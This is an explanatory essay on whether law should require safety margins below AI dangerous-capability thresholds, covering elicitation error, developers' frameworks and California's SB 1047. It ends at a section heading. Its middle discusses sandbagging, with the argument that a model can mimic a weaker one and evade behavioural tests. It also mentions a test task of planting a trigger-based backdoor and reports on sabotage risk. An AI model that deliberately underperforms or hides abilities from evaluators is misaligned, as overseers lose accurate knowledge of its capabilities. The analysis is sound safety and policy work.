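# Safety margins below AI capability thresholds: should the law require them, and how wide?

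## What is a safety margin below a capability threshold, and what must it absorb?

Developers of the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, or breaking into computer networks without human guidance. Some laws, codes of practice and company policies attach duties to the results. A capability threshold, or red line, is the level of dangerous ability at which such a rule requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. Because a test can understate what a model can do, and models often become more capable after the test, a rule may require action at a lower result. The distance between that lower result and the red line is the safety margin. Some developers' frameworks, including Anthropic's first policy, call it a safety buffer.

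### From a test to a duty

To write such a rule, experts first describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then work out which abilities it would need. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for its most capable models, follows this approach, defining each of its thresholds, or "critical capability levels," as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths.

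Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, such as an amateur using a chatbot to build a bioweapon, so they choose stand-in tasks. One example, from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is checking whether the chatbot helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Evaluators then decide which score corresponds to the capability threshold, and the rule ties its consequences to that score. A typical consequence, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of developers' commitments, is a promise to stop deployment if the dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards do. A legislature can write the same tasks, scores and consequences into a statute.

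In a hypothetical example, a test consists of steps in a network attack, and experts judge that a model able to complete 60% of them would give attackers serious help. The red line is therefore 60%. The rule also sets a lower alert threshold, which triggers closer study or safeguards, at 40%, so the margin is 20 percentage points. A new model scores 35%, below the alert threshold, and the developer releases it.

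Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success proves the ability is there, while a failure may mean either that the model could not do the task or that the testers did not bring the ability out. The 35% score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but only for tasks like those in the test, because a model may have memorised answers from its training data and a stand-in task may be easier than the real one. It is not a lower bound on how much damage an attacker could do.

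Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Testers do it by improving the instructions, adding tools, training the model further on selected examples (fine-tuning) or letting it spend more computing on each task. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can carry out tasks. Suppose somebody writes a better scaffold some months after release, and the same model now completes 52% of the steps. The extra 17 points are an unelicited gain, meaning ability that the test did not show and that the model already had or someone could cheaply add after testing. The margin was wide enough in this case, because the model is still 8 points below the red line.

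### What uses the margin up

Part of any score is luck. A model may happen to get questions that suit it, and it may solve a task on one run and fail on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for questions marked right or wrong. The standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n the number of questions, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For the invented model, a test of 100 questions gives an interval from about 26% to 44%, which includes the alert threshold. With 400 questions the interval narrows to between 30.3% and 39.7%, just under the threshold. The error is larger when questions are related. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions concerned the same passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the simple formula gave.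 Tripling the error would widen the 400-question interval to roughly 21% to 49%.

Agents, meaning models that act repeatedly through a scaffold, also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. A single agent's scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. Testers can make random error almost as small as they like by adding questions and repeating runs, but repeating runs alone doesn't reduce the error from an unlucky choice of questions.

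Attackers can exploit the same randomness. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks on the first attempt, but 52.9% in at least one of five attempts. Someone who can see whether a break-in has worked can try again, so a test that allows one attempt per task will understate what that person can achieve.

That is already a case of poor elicitation on the day of the test. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on the testers' choices. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, they varied five features of a coding agent across 432 configurations and four scientific tasks. The information the agent had about the task at the start mattered more than its time limit or the size of the underlying model. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a strong enough model, to use it. Asking the agent to check its work barely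 changed its behaviour, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed it a lot. The tasks were in astronomy and genomics, so the effect sizes may not carry over to weapons or hacking. But testers who leave a model to work out a task on its own may still measure much less capability than a misuser with good instructions would get.

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposes in its example protocol that elicitation is not good enough if another team could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance" on the test. Testers can reduce this error with more skill, time and money. The most demanding version, worst-case elicitation, tries to match what the most capable realistic misuser could draw out of the model. Even then, testers cannot confirm that they have drawn out everything the model can do.

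Tests before a model's release cannot measure the gains from techniques and tools, such as new scaffolds, that people develop afterward. Testers can only estimate those gains from past ones. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify that a system is safe, concludes that anyone who argues from a model's inability to cause harm must show a large margin, because later scaffolds may make the model dangerous. Models that reason at length before they answer add to the difficulty because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, users can often make them more capable just by paying for more computing.

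How much a safety margin must absorb depends heavily on how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access and test the model again when a new technique appears. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, so its margin has to cover every later improvement from the first day.

The last source of error is growth between tests while a model is still in training. Say the invented model gains 5 points a month and the developer tests it every three months. It could pass one test at 39% and reach 54% by the next. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes alert thresholds set so that a model under the alert should be unlikely to reach the red line before the next regular test. Monthly testing would cut the growth between tests from 15 points to 5, while a better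 test would not reduce it. This growth matters even before release, since thieves can steal the model and the developer's own staff can use it.

All of these can use up the same margin. The better scaffold added 17 points and three months of training add 15, so a model at 35% could reach 67% if the gains add up. A 20-point margin covers either gain alone but not both.

### A missed danger and a false alarm

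Small changes to the invented numbers are enough to produce the two ways in which a margin goes wrong.

| Score on test day | Best score anyone later obtains | Alert at 40% | Red line at 60% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 52% | silent | not crossed | the margin is wide enough |
| 38% | 63% | silent | crossed | missed danger |
| 45% | 50% | triggered | not crossed | false alarm |
| 45% | 66% | triggered | crossed | warning in time |

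The missed danger has a close parallel in real measurements of harmless software repairs. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 34.9% of the tasks with one scaffold and 63.5% with another. The scaffold with more features gave the lower figure, so a tester who chose it as the more thorough option would have understated the model's success rate by nearly 29 percentage points.

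Lowering the alert threshold to 30% would catch the model that scored 38%, but also the one that scored 35% and never got past 52%. This is over-inclusion, which means placing duties on models that would never have reached the red line. No alert threshold classifies all four models in the table correctly, because two of them scored 45% on test day and ended up on opposite sides of the red line.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alert triggers. METR suggests that developers should usually respond by pausing to build better tests before paying for costly safeguards against a risk that may not exist. Because a developer under commercial pressure can design the new tests so that the model passes, METR also wants independent experts to examine them. Frequent false alarms are acceptable if an alert leads to a few weeks of closer testing, but not if it blocks a release.

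### What a margin is not

Adding a margin below a red line is different from lowering the red line. If a legislature lowers the red line from 60% to 40%, it declares that ability at 40% is dangerous in itself. With a margin, 60% remains the dangerous level and 40% is a reason to examine the model more closely. Google's framework separates the two. When a model triggers an alert but closer study finds it still far from the critical level, the company may reset the alert threshold. The framework also has "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe risks at lower levels of ability, and these carry their own mitigations. A statute that imposed the full set of duties at 40%, with no way to show that the model is far from 60%, would have a red line at 40% even if it called that number a margin.

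A safety margin allows for uncertainty about what a model can do, whereas safeguards on a released model limit what people can get out of the abilities it has. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do and protecting the parameters against theft. The distinction matters in practice for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the parameters can remove the refusals and run the model unmonitored.

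A safety margin has to cover errors that a confidence interval leaves out. The two are easily confused because both put a band around a score, but the interval covers only random error, meaning how far the score might move if the testers drew other questions or ran the same test again. It doesn't account for scaffolds they did not try. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body, lists proper elicitation and statistical uncertainty as separate requirements. METR handles them in separate steps. First, the whole 95% interval must lie below the threshold; otherwise the testers run more tasks or treat the model as over the threshold. Then they raise the score to allow for later elicitation, further training or open release, and compare the result with the threshold.

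That second step is equivalent to a margin, because adding 20 points to a score of 35% and comparing the resulting 55% with a red line of 60% gives the same answer as comparing 35% with 40%. Adding points is convenient because a developer can add more for an open release than for a limited one without changing the red line.

### Can a test show that a model lacks an ability?

Any margin assumes that a low score is at least some evidence of low ability. Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, dispute this. They argue that a failed task shows only that the model failed under the methods the testers tried, and that testers have no principled way to tell whether those methods were the best possible. The model might succeed with new scaffolds, further training, or in-context learning, its capacity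 to pick up a skill from material in its instructions. They conclude that a test cannot set an upper bound on ability and that a failure is not strong evidence that the ability is absent. Their main illustration comes from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of one class of vulnerability, a score no plausible alert threshold would have flagged, and then 71% with a scaffold from a project called Naptime.

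They also object to margins directly. An alert threshold works only if a model develops lesser, measurable abilities before the dangerous ones. The gap between the two may be smaller than the developer expects, so that the model crosses it between two tests. Or the same improvement may produce both at once, with no warning.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalizes part of the argument. He describes the model under test and its evaluator by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and some more, can answer as if it drew fewer, and its replies will give no sign of this. A model that draws fewer distinctions than its evaluator cannot fake the missing ones. Passing a test therefore sets a lower bound on the model's ability but not an upper bound. An evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation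 of a weaker model, however much they question it. Mahran concludes that a safety argument resting on behaviour alone must assume the model's cooperation. His theorems show that concealment is possible but do not measure how often it happens. They also cover only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for success at a task.

If this is right, a margin is useless against a model that underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). A model that deliberately scores 35% could have a true ability of 50% or 95%, so widening the margin from 20 points to 30 adds no assurance. A rule meant to address sandbagging needs evidence other than the score.

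Misuse by people is easier to assess, as Barnett and Thiergart concede, because testers then need to consider only what humans can get the model to do. The margin becomes an estimate of the gap between the best efforts of testers and attackers. That gap is finite, and past gains are evidence of its size. Testers can even start ahead if they have versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune. They lose that advantage when the parameters leak or the developer publishes them.

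A model's failure on a test is not always weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. Nobody has established an upper bound on the abilities of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, yet *Safety Cases* reasonably treats it as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Distance below the red line is therefore some evidence of safety. In March 2024, METR gave an estimate for models much weaker than those of 2026. If a model's score on METR's tasks corresponded to less than an hour of skilled human work, the actions METR considered, including open deployment and a further scale-up in training, seemed unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is right that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous ability exists.

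The argument rules out a guarantee but still allows an estimate. The law should therefore not treat a score below the alert threshold as permanent certification, because the estimate behind it goes out of date whenever someone publishes a better scaffold or a cheaper way to fine-tune. The law can make the result expire after a fixed time, or require a new test when techniques change, as long as the developer still controls the model.

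## How have developers built margins into their own frameworks?

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments about when it would train and release more capable models. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) set a safety margin of a factor of six in "effective compute", so that a warning would come while a model was still that far below the capability threshold. Thirteen months later the company dropped the number, for reasons that also matter to anyone who wants to set a margin in law. Google DeepMind has relied on alert thresholds without publishing how large a margin they provide. Anthropic and OpenAI have also applied safeguards to models that may not have needed them, because they could no longer tell from their tests whether the safeguards were necessary.

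### A buffer measured in training compute

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. The red line was the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until it could protect the parameters from theft, and not to release one until it had further safeguards against misuse.

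Stopping just short of a capability threshold is hard because models come in discrete sizes, testing one halfway through training takes effort, and serious tests are slow, usually because they involve fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early and repeated them at fixed intervals of effective compute.

Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train a model if nobody had improved the methods. If a company trains a new model with twice the computation of its last one, and better methods make each unit of computation worth 1.5 times as much, effective compute triples. Anthropic proposed to estimate it from scaling curves, which show, for example, how a model's prediction error on test text falls as training computation grows. If the new model's error is what the old methods would have reached with three times the last model's computation,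 effective compute has tripled.

Multiples of compute are a convenient unit for scheduling tests, because a company knows roughly how much computation it is about to use. They are much less useful for measuring how far a model is from a capability threshold. Average prediction error tracks general ability, and nobody knows how many multiples separate a model that is useless to a bioweapons amateur from one that would help.

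Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It planned a sixfold buffer in effective compute, larger than the testing interval, so that training could safely continue during evaluations.

### What the buffer had left over

If a model falls just short of the alarm at one test, and its effective compute at that point is set to 1, the red line is at about 6. The company keeps training, and the next test is due when effective compute reaches 4. By then the model has used up most of the buffer with no new test, and the remaining distance is 6/4, or 1.5x. That 1.5x has to cover the training that continues during the tests, any failure by the testers to bring out the model's full ability, and any gains people find afterwards.

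The later version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimates that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It attributes 4.2x a year to more computation, 2.8x to better algorithms and, on an informal estimate, 3x to techniques applied after training. At 3x a year, post-training techniques add about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. The leftover 1.5x would therefore have covered average gains from these techniques for one quarter, with little left for anything else, but not for the six-month interval that Anthropic later adopted. At 35-fold a year, the whole 6x buffer equals about six months of progress.

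These are averages for the industry's leading models, and the 3x is a guess, so the calculation gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. A later section covers measured gains from single techniques, which vary widely.

Anthropic's definition of level 3 included some of the capability that testing might not elicit, which left less for the 1.5x margin to cover. A model counted as level 3 if it already had the dangerous ability, or could acquire it through post-training techniques that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic meant the best elicitation techniques it knew of at the time. Trained refusals did not affect the classification, because Anthropic thought anyone with the model's parameters could almost certainly remove them for less than 1% of the training cost.

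The clause covered only techniques that existed on the day of the test. When discussing the possible theft of a level 3 model, Anthropic acknowledged that future post-training gains are hard to estimate. It suggested that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for how quickly elicitation improves.

### The alarm: half the tasks, one success in ten

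Anthropic translated the sixfold buffer into a test score for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to gather resources, run itself on computers and avoid being shut down. The test was to consist of tasks that would take a competent human expert two to eight hours, with five listed as placeholders. One asked the model to fine-tune an open model so that it misbehaved when asked one particular question. Another asked it to add an administration page to a widely used web-programming library. Each attempt could use up to about $1,000 of computation, which Anthropic took to be roughly the price of eight hours of expert work.

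A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic counted one success in ten as a pass because it thought somebody could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one without great effort.

That rule is much stricter than "half the tasks" sounds. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each of five tasks, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of solving at least three of the five is about 77%. A model that fails nine times out of ten would therefore usually set off the alarm. This partly addresses the problem, raised in the last section, that an attacker can keep trying.

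Anthropic called the 50% score a conservative choice that implemented the sixfold buffer, but the policy contains no calculation showing that a model at this score is a factor of six away from level 3. The tasks were meant to be easier than real autonomous replication, so some distance is likely, but its size was a matter of judgement.

### What the alarm set off

If the alarm sounded and the level 3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and work out how close the model really was to the capability threshold.

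The policy had a procedure for an alarm that proved too cautious. If the analysis showed that the buffer was wider than 6x, and confirmed that the model neither posed level 3 risks nor came close to posing them, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. The board of directors had to approve any amendment, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. The company had an interest in restarting and could write the easier test itself, though it had to do so in a public document. These requirements only partly address METR's warning about developers who redesign tests under commercial pressure, since no independent expert had to agree.

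If a model really was close to level 3, its training would stay paused until the next level was defined and the security measures were in place. If a model had already crossed that threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the parameters and convene its chief executive and head of security to decide whether to delete them. Under the policy, if a released model turned out to have been under-tested and could in fact pass the tests, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. It expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw the model altogether.

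### Was the Claude 3 "yellow line" a margin?

Anthropic's test report on Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model in early 2024, called the half-the-tasks score a "yellow line". That May, the company explained that yellow-line tests were easier to run than tests for the red line itself, and that it designed them so that any model that failed one would also fail the red-line test. An employee said a test might, for example, leave out the step in which the model registers a lookalike web address, because good ones are limited. If a model crossed a yellow line, the company would have to pause until it had stronger safeguards or new tests showed that the model was below the red line.

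A critic who tracks developers' commitments objected that the main text of the 2023 policy defined the level 3 autonomy threshold itself as a 50% success rate on the tasks in the appendix. On that reading, 50% was the red line, and calling it a yellow line removed the margin below it and turned a firm commitment into a prompt for further study. Anthropic's defenders pointed to the appendix, which described the tasks as warning signs, called the five examples placeholders and stated that the 50% figure implemented the buffer. They read level 3 as a 50% success rate on the whole class of tasks lasting two to eight hours, with the five-task test only a stand-in for that class.

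The critic withdrew the accusation in October 2024 and accepted that the policy had been ambiguous. The dispute had no practical effect, because nobody involved thought that Claude 3 Opus had reached the score. But the policy used one figure both to define the dangerous level of capability and to warn that a model was approaching it, and careful readers disagreed about whether there was any margin between the two. A statute would need to state the red line and the alert threshold separately.

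In the Claude 3 report, Anthropic's teams also guessed how likely the model would be to pass the yellow lines after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining. They put the chance at roughly 30% for the autonomy line, 30% for at least one line on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for hacking. When an outside reader asked what probability would count as already having crossed a line, an employee answered that the yellow lines were a buffer below the red lines, so it was reasonable to keep going more or less whatever the probability. He added that people were reading too much confidence into the 30%, partly because the teams expected to write new yellow lines before the next round.

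His argument holds only if the distance from yellow to red was large, and Anthropic's evidence for that was thin. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, kept on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) said that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It thought the risk was minimal for the time being, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. It also found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step.

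Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. An employee on the team that stress-tests its evaluations corrected this in a public discussion, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. GPT-2 looks safe for the same reason. The argument was probably sound for the models of 2024, but it weakens with each new model, and it doesn't justify a margin of six rather than three or twenty.

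### Why the numbers went

The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger. It required a full assessment when a model's performance on automated tests had improved by the equivalent of 4x effective compute, or when six months of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. If neither had happened, no further testing was necessary. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. It measured the second trigger in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of better elicitation.

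Anthropic replaced both the 6x buffer and the 1% clause with a general standard, explaining that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Testers had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. They had to test versions without safety training, allow for scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and informally forecast how far scores would rise before the next round of testing. The standard included headroom in case a model was stolen or modified in the months after testing, though Anthropic admitted that the size of future gains in capability was very difficult to estimate.

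The margin therefore remained as a requirement that a model be "sufficiently far" below the threshold. One provision let the margin vary by model. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could cap further training at less than a 4x increase until safeguards were ready.

Anthropic decided that autonomous abilities at the level it first considered would not call for level 3 safeguards after all, so reaching that level now led only to more testing and faster preparation. By the company's own later judgement, its 2023 red line had been too broad. If a legislature had copied that line into a statute in 2023, it would have had to amend the law within about thirteen months or keep imposing duties that Anthropic no longer thought necessary.

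An analyst at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, complained that the new policy replaced measurable thresholds with descriptions and made it easier to move the goalposts as models improved. Others answered that the old thresholds had never been as precise as they looked, since the tasks were placeholders. Both points are fair. Anthropic lost little knowledge by dropping the 6x margin, because it had never been able to measure it, but outsiders lost the ability to check. Anybody could count the days between tests and see that a three-day delay was a breach, whereas under the new policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

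Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, effective February 2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the world could end up less safe. It also wrote that it could not say in advance, in any detail, which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Its recommendations ask developers for a strong argument that a risk is contained. Anthropic conceded that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's, and it thought the best remedy would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

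Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) contains neither the 4x interval nor any numerical buffer. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

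| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that triggers full testing | 4x effective compute | 4x effective compute | no figure |
| Calendar interval | 3 months | 6 months | risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| Size of the margin | 6x effective compute | "sufficiently far" below the threshold | no set margin; a reasoned risk assessment |
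| Gains after testing | techniques costing under 1% of training | techniques a moderately resourced group could use | no fixed rule |
| Autonomy test | half the tasks, one success in ten | checkpoint that leads to more testing | no fixed score |

Compute multiples remain only in the red line for AI that automates AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework counts the line as crossed if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at double its earlier rate. In Anthropic's example, a year that would normally bring a 9x effective scale-up would bring 81x instead. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Because a margin has to be measured from a fixed line, these revisions make one hard to set.

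### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and called its alerts "early warning evaluations". The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with an "adequate" safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds.

Anthropic had set the size of its buffer and then chosen a shorter testing interval to fit inside it, whereas Google set the interval first and let the buffer follow from it. If effective compute can grow sixfold between tests, as Google's interval allows, an alert must be set at least 6x below the critical level to catch a model in time, before any allowance for poor elicitation or later gains. That interval alone would have used up Anthropic's entire buffer.

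Google's models have since triggered its alerts. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first critical level in hacking, but not the level itself. Google released the model and responded to the alert by testing hacking ability more often and speeding up work on safeguards. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more computation on each answer, reported an alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the hacking case, the alert led first to closer study, as METR recommends.

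Google's 2026 framework lets the company reset an alert threshold, the same remedy for false alarms that Anthropic adopted in 2023. The framework sets no margin, in compute or test scores, for outsiders to check a reset against, so they can tell whether it is justified or merely convenient only if Google publishes the study behind it.

### Safeguards for a model that may not need them

Precautionary classification means applying the safeguards for a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached it. Anthropic made this a rule in the second version of its framework. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it, then run further tests to make sure the next threshold up was still out of reach. The company expected there might be a long period in which it could not show that models were close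 to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

That period began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but said it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for every earlier model. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on its own computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release at that level.

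OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) records the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, in February 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, would reach "Critical", the top level of its framework. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began a limited release two days later.

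In each of these cases the developer kept a margin, but nobody had set its width beforehand. The better a developer's tests, the closer a model can get to the red line before the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous ability and has to apply safeguards. Unlike a fixed 6x margin, this approach rewards better testing. It also works when a model passes nearly all the stand-in tasks, which is common. A numerical margin is no help once the score is at the top of the scale, but a developer that bears the burden of proof still has to apply safeguards unless it can rule out the ability another way.

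The drawback is that the developer decides when it has ruled something out, and a company in a hurry may accept weak evidence. A rule such as "half the tasks, one success in ten" is crude, but an auditor can apply it. The cases so far have also been easy tests of the method. Anthropic and OpenAI could release Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex with safeguards they already had, so the precaution caused some friction but lost them few sales. A developer without adequate safeguards ready would have to hold the model back, and might then be slower to acknowledge its doubts.

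Anthropic took a softer approach with automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Reaching it would have required the company to make a documented case that it had contained the risks from a model with misaligned goals. Anthropic wrote that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgements than it liked. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which met much of the documentation requirement, without declaring that the model had reached the threshold.

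### Cheap tests before expensive ones

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects companies' promises to stop deployment. To keep such a promise, a company needs warning, and the cheapest way to get it is an easy test that any dangerous model would pass. Anthropic's first policy allowed testing in stages, so that a model that did badly on a simple multiple-choice test did not have to go through the full, expensive evaluation.

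The second version applied the idea to AI research. If a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, Anthropic would conclude that it could not automate a researcher's work. Once a model reached this checkpoint, the company would aim to have its level 3 security in place, or nearly so, publish an update and start testing for the full threshold. METR's limit of one hour of skilled human work follows the same logic.

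A regulator could state an early threshold of this kind in a sentence, and a small developer could afford to test for it. It works as a margin only if the easy ability comes before the dangerous one, an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart attack, and if testers put real effort into elicitation even on the easy test. It stops being useful once ordinary models pass it, because every new model then has to go through the full evaluation. A rule that relied on one would need a new early threshold each time that happened. For automated research, Anthropic suggested in July 2026 that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible, but it has not set any.

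## What margin language have California and other US states written?

In 2024 California's legislature came close to putting a safety margin into law. Early drafts of SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most powerful AI models, exempted a developer from most of its duties if a model stayed below the dangerous level by "a reasonable margin for safety". No draft gave that margin a size. In June an Assembly committee removed the exemption and the margin with it, since the margin served only to decide who qualified. The governor vetoed the bill in September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish how they set their thresholds.

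### The price of an exemption

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which the spring drafts defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. The leading models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy in its possession, and write a safety protocol that set out its tests. Before release, the developer had to add safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

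The bill's threshold was a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and threats of comparable severity.

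The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to do so "when accounting for a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications".

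Before training, a developer could qualify a planned model by arguing that it would do worse on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than another model that had already qualified. After training, the developer could also qualify the finished model by testing it against results that its own protocol had named as good enough. The protocol had to explain how the tests allowed for a reasonable margin, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

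The bill therefore set no number, but it would have made each frontier developer write one down before seeing its test score. That would have improved on Anthropic's first policy, whose readers disagreed about whether 50% was the red line or the warning level.

### How much caution did the wording demand?

The clause contained several overlapping precautions. The definition of hazardous capability already counted abilities that appeared only after fine-tuning and other modifications "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". A developer also had to allow for later modifications, leave a margin, and rule out the model coming close to a hazardous capability. Industry complained about the wording of this last requirement.

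The invented model scored 35% on test day and 52% with a better scaffold, against a red line of 60%. If outside experts had found that scaffold, the bill would have treated 52% as the model's ability. Only 8 points would have remained to cover the margin and any modifications nobody had made yet, and a regulator might have considered 52% close to the red line. A 20-point margin was wide enough for this model, but its developer could easily have failed to qualify under the bill.

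The drafters may not have meant all these allowances to be added together. The clause on experts could cover current techniques, and the phrase on posttraining modifications could cover future ones. Even then, "margin" and "come close" seem to provide the same allowance.

SB 1047 also put no limit on the cost or timing of the modifications that a developer had to consider, which included further training, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. Anthropic's policy at the time covered only known techniques that cost less than 1% as much as training. From 5 June, the bill treated a model as new if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original training compute, which suggests that the margin had to cover any fine-tuning up to that level.

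One supporter of the bill, who published a detailed analysis of it, proposed a limit of 25% on both extra compute and extra cost, counting only methods that appeared within the next two years. Anthropic's rough estimate is that such methods increase effective compute 3x a year, so two years of them would increase it about 9x, more than the company's 6x buffer. The same supporter thought a much tighter limit of 2% extra compute, counting only current methods, would probably not add much risk.

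### Who would have judged what was reasonable?

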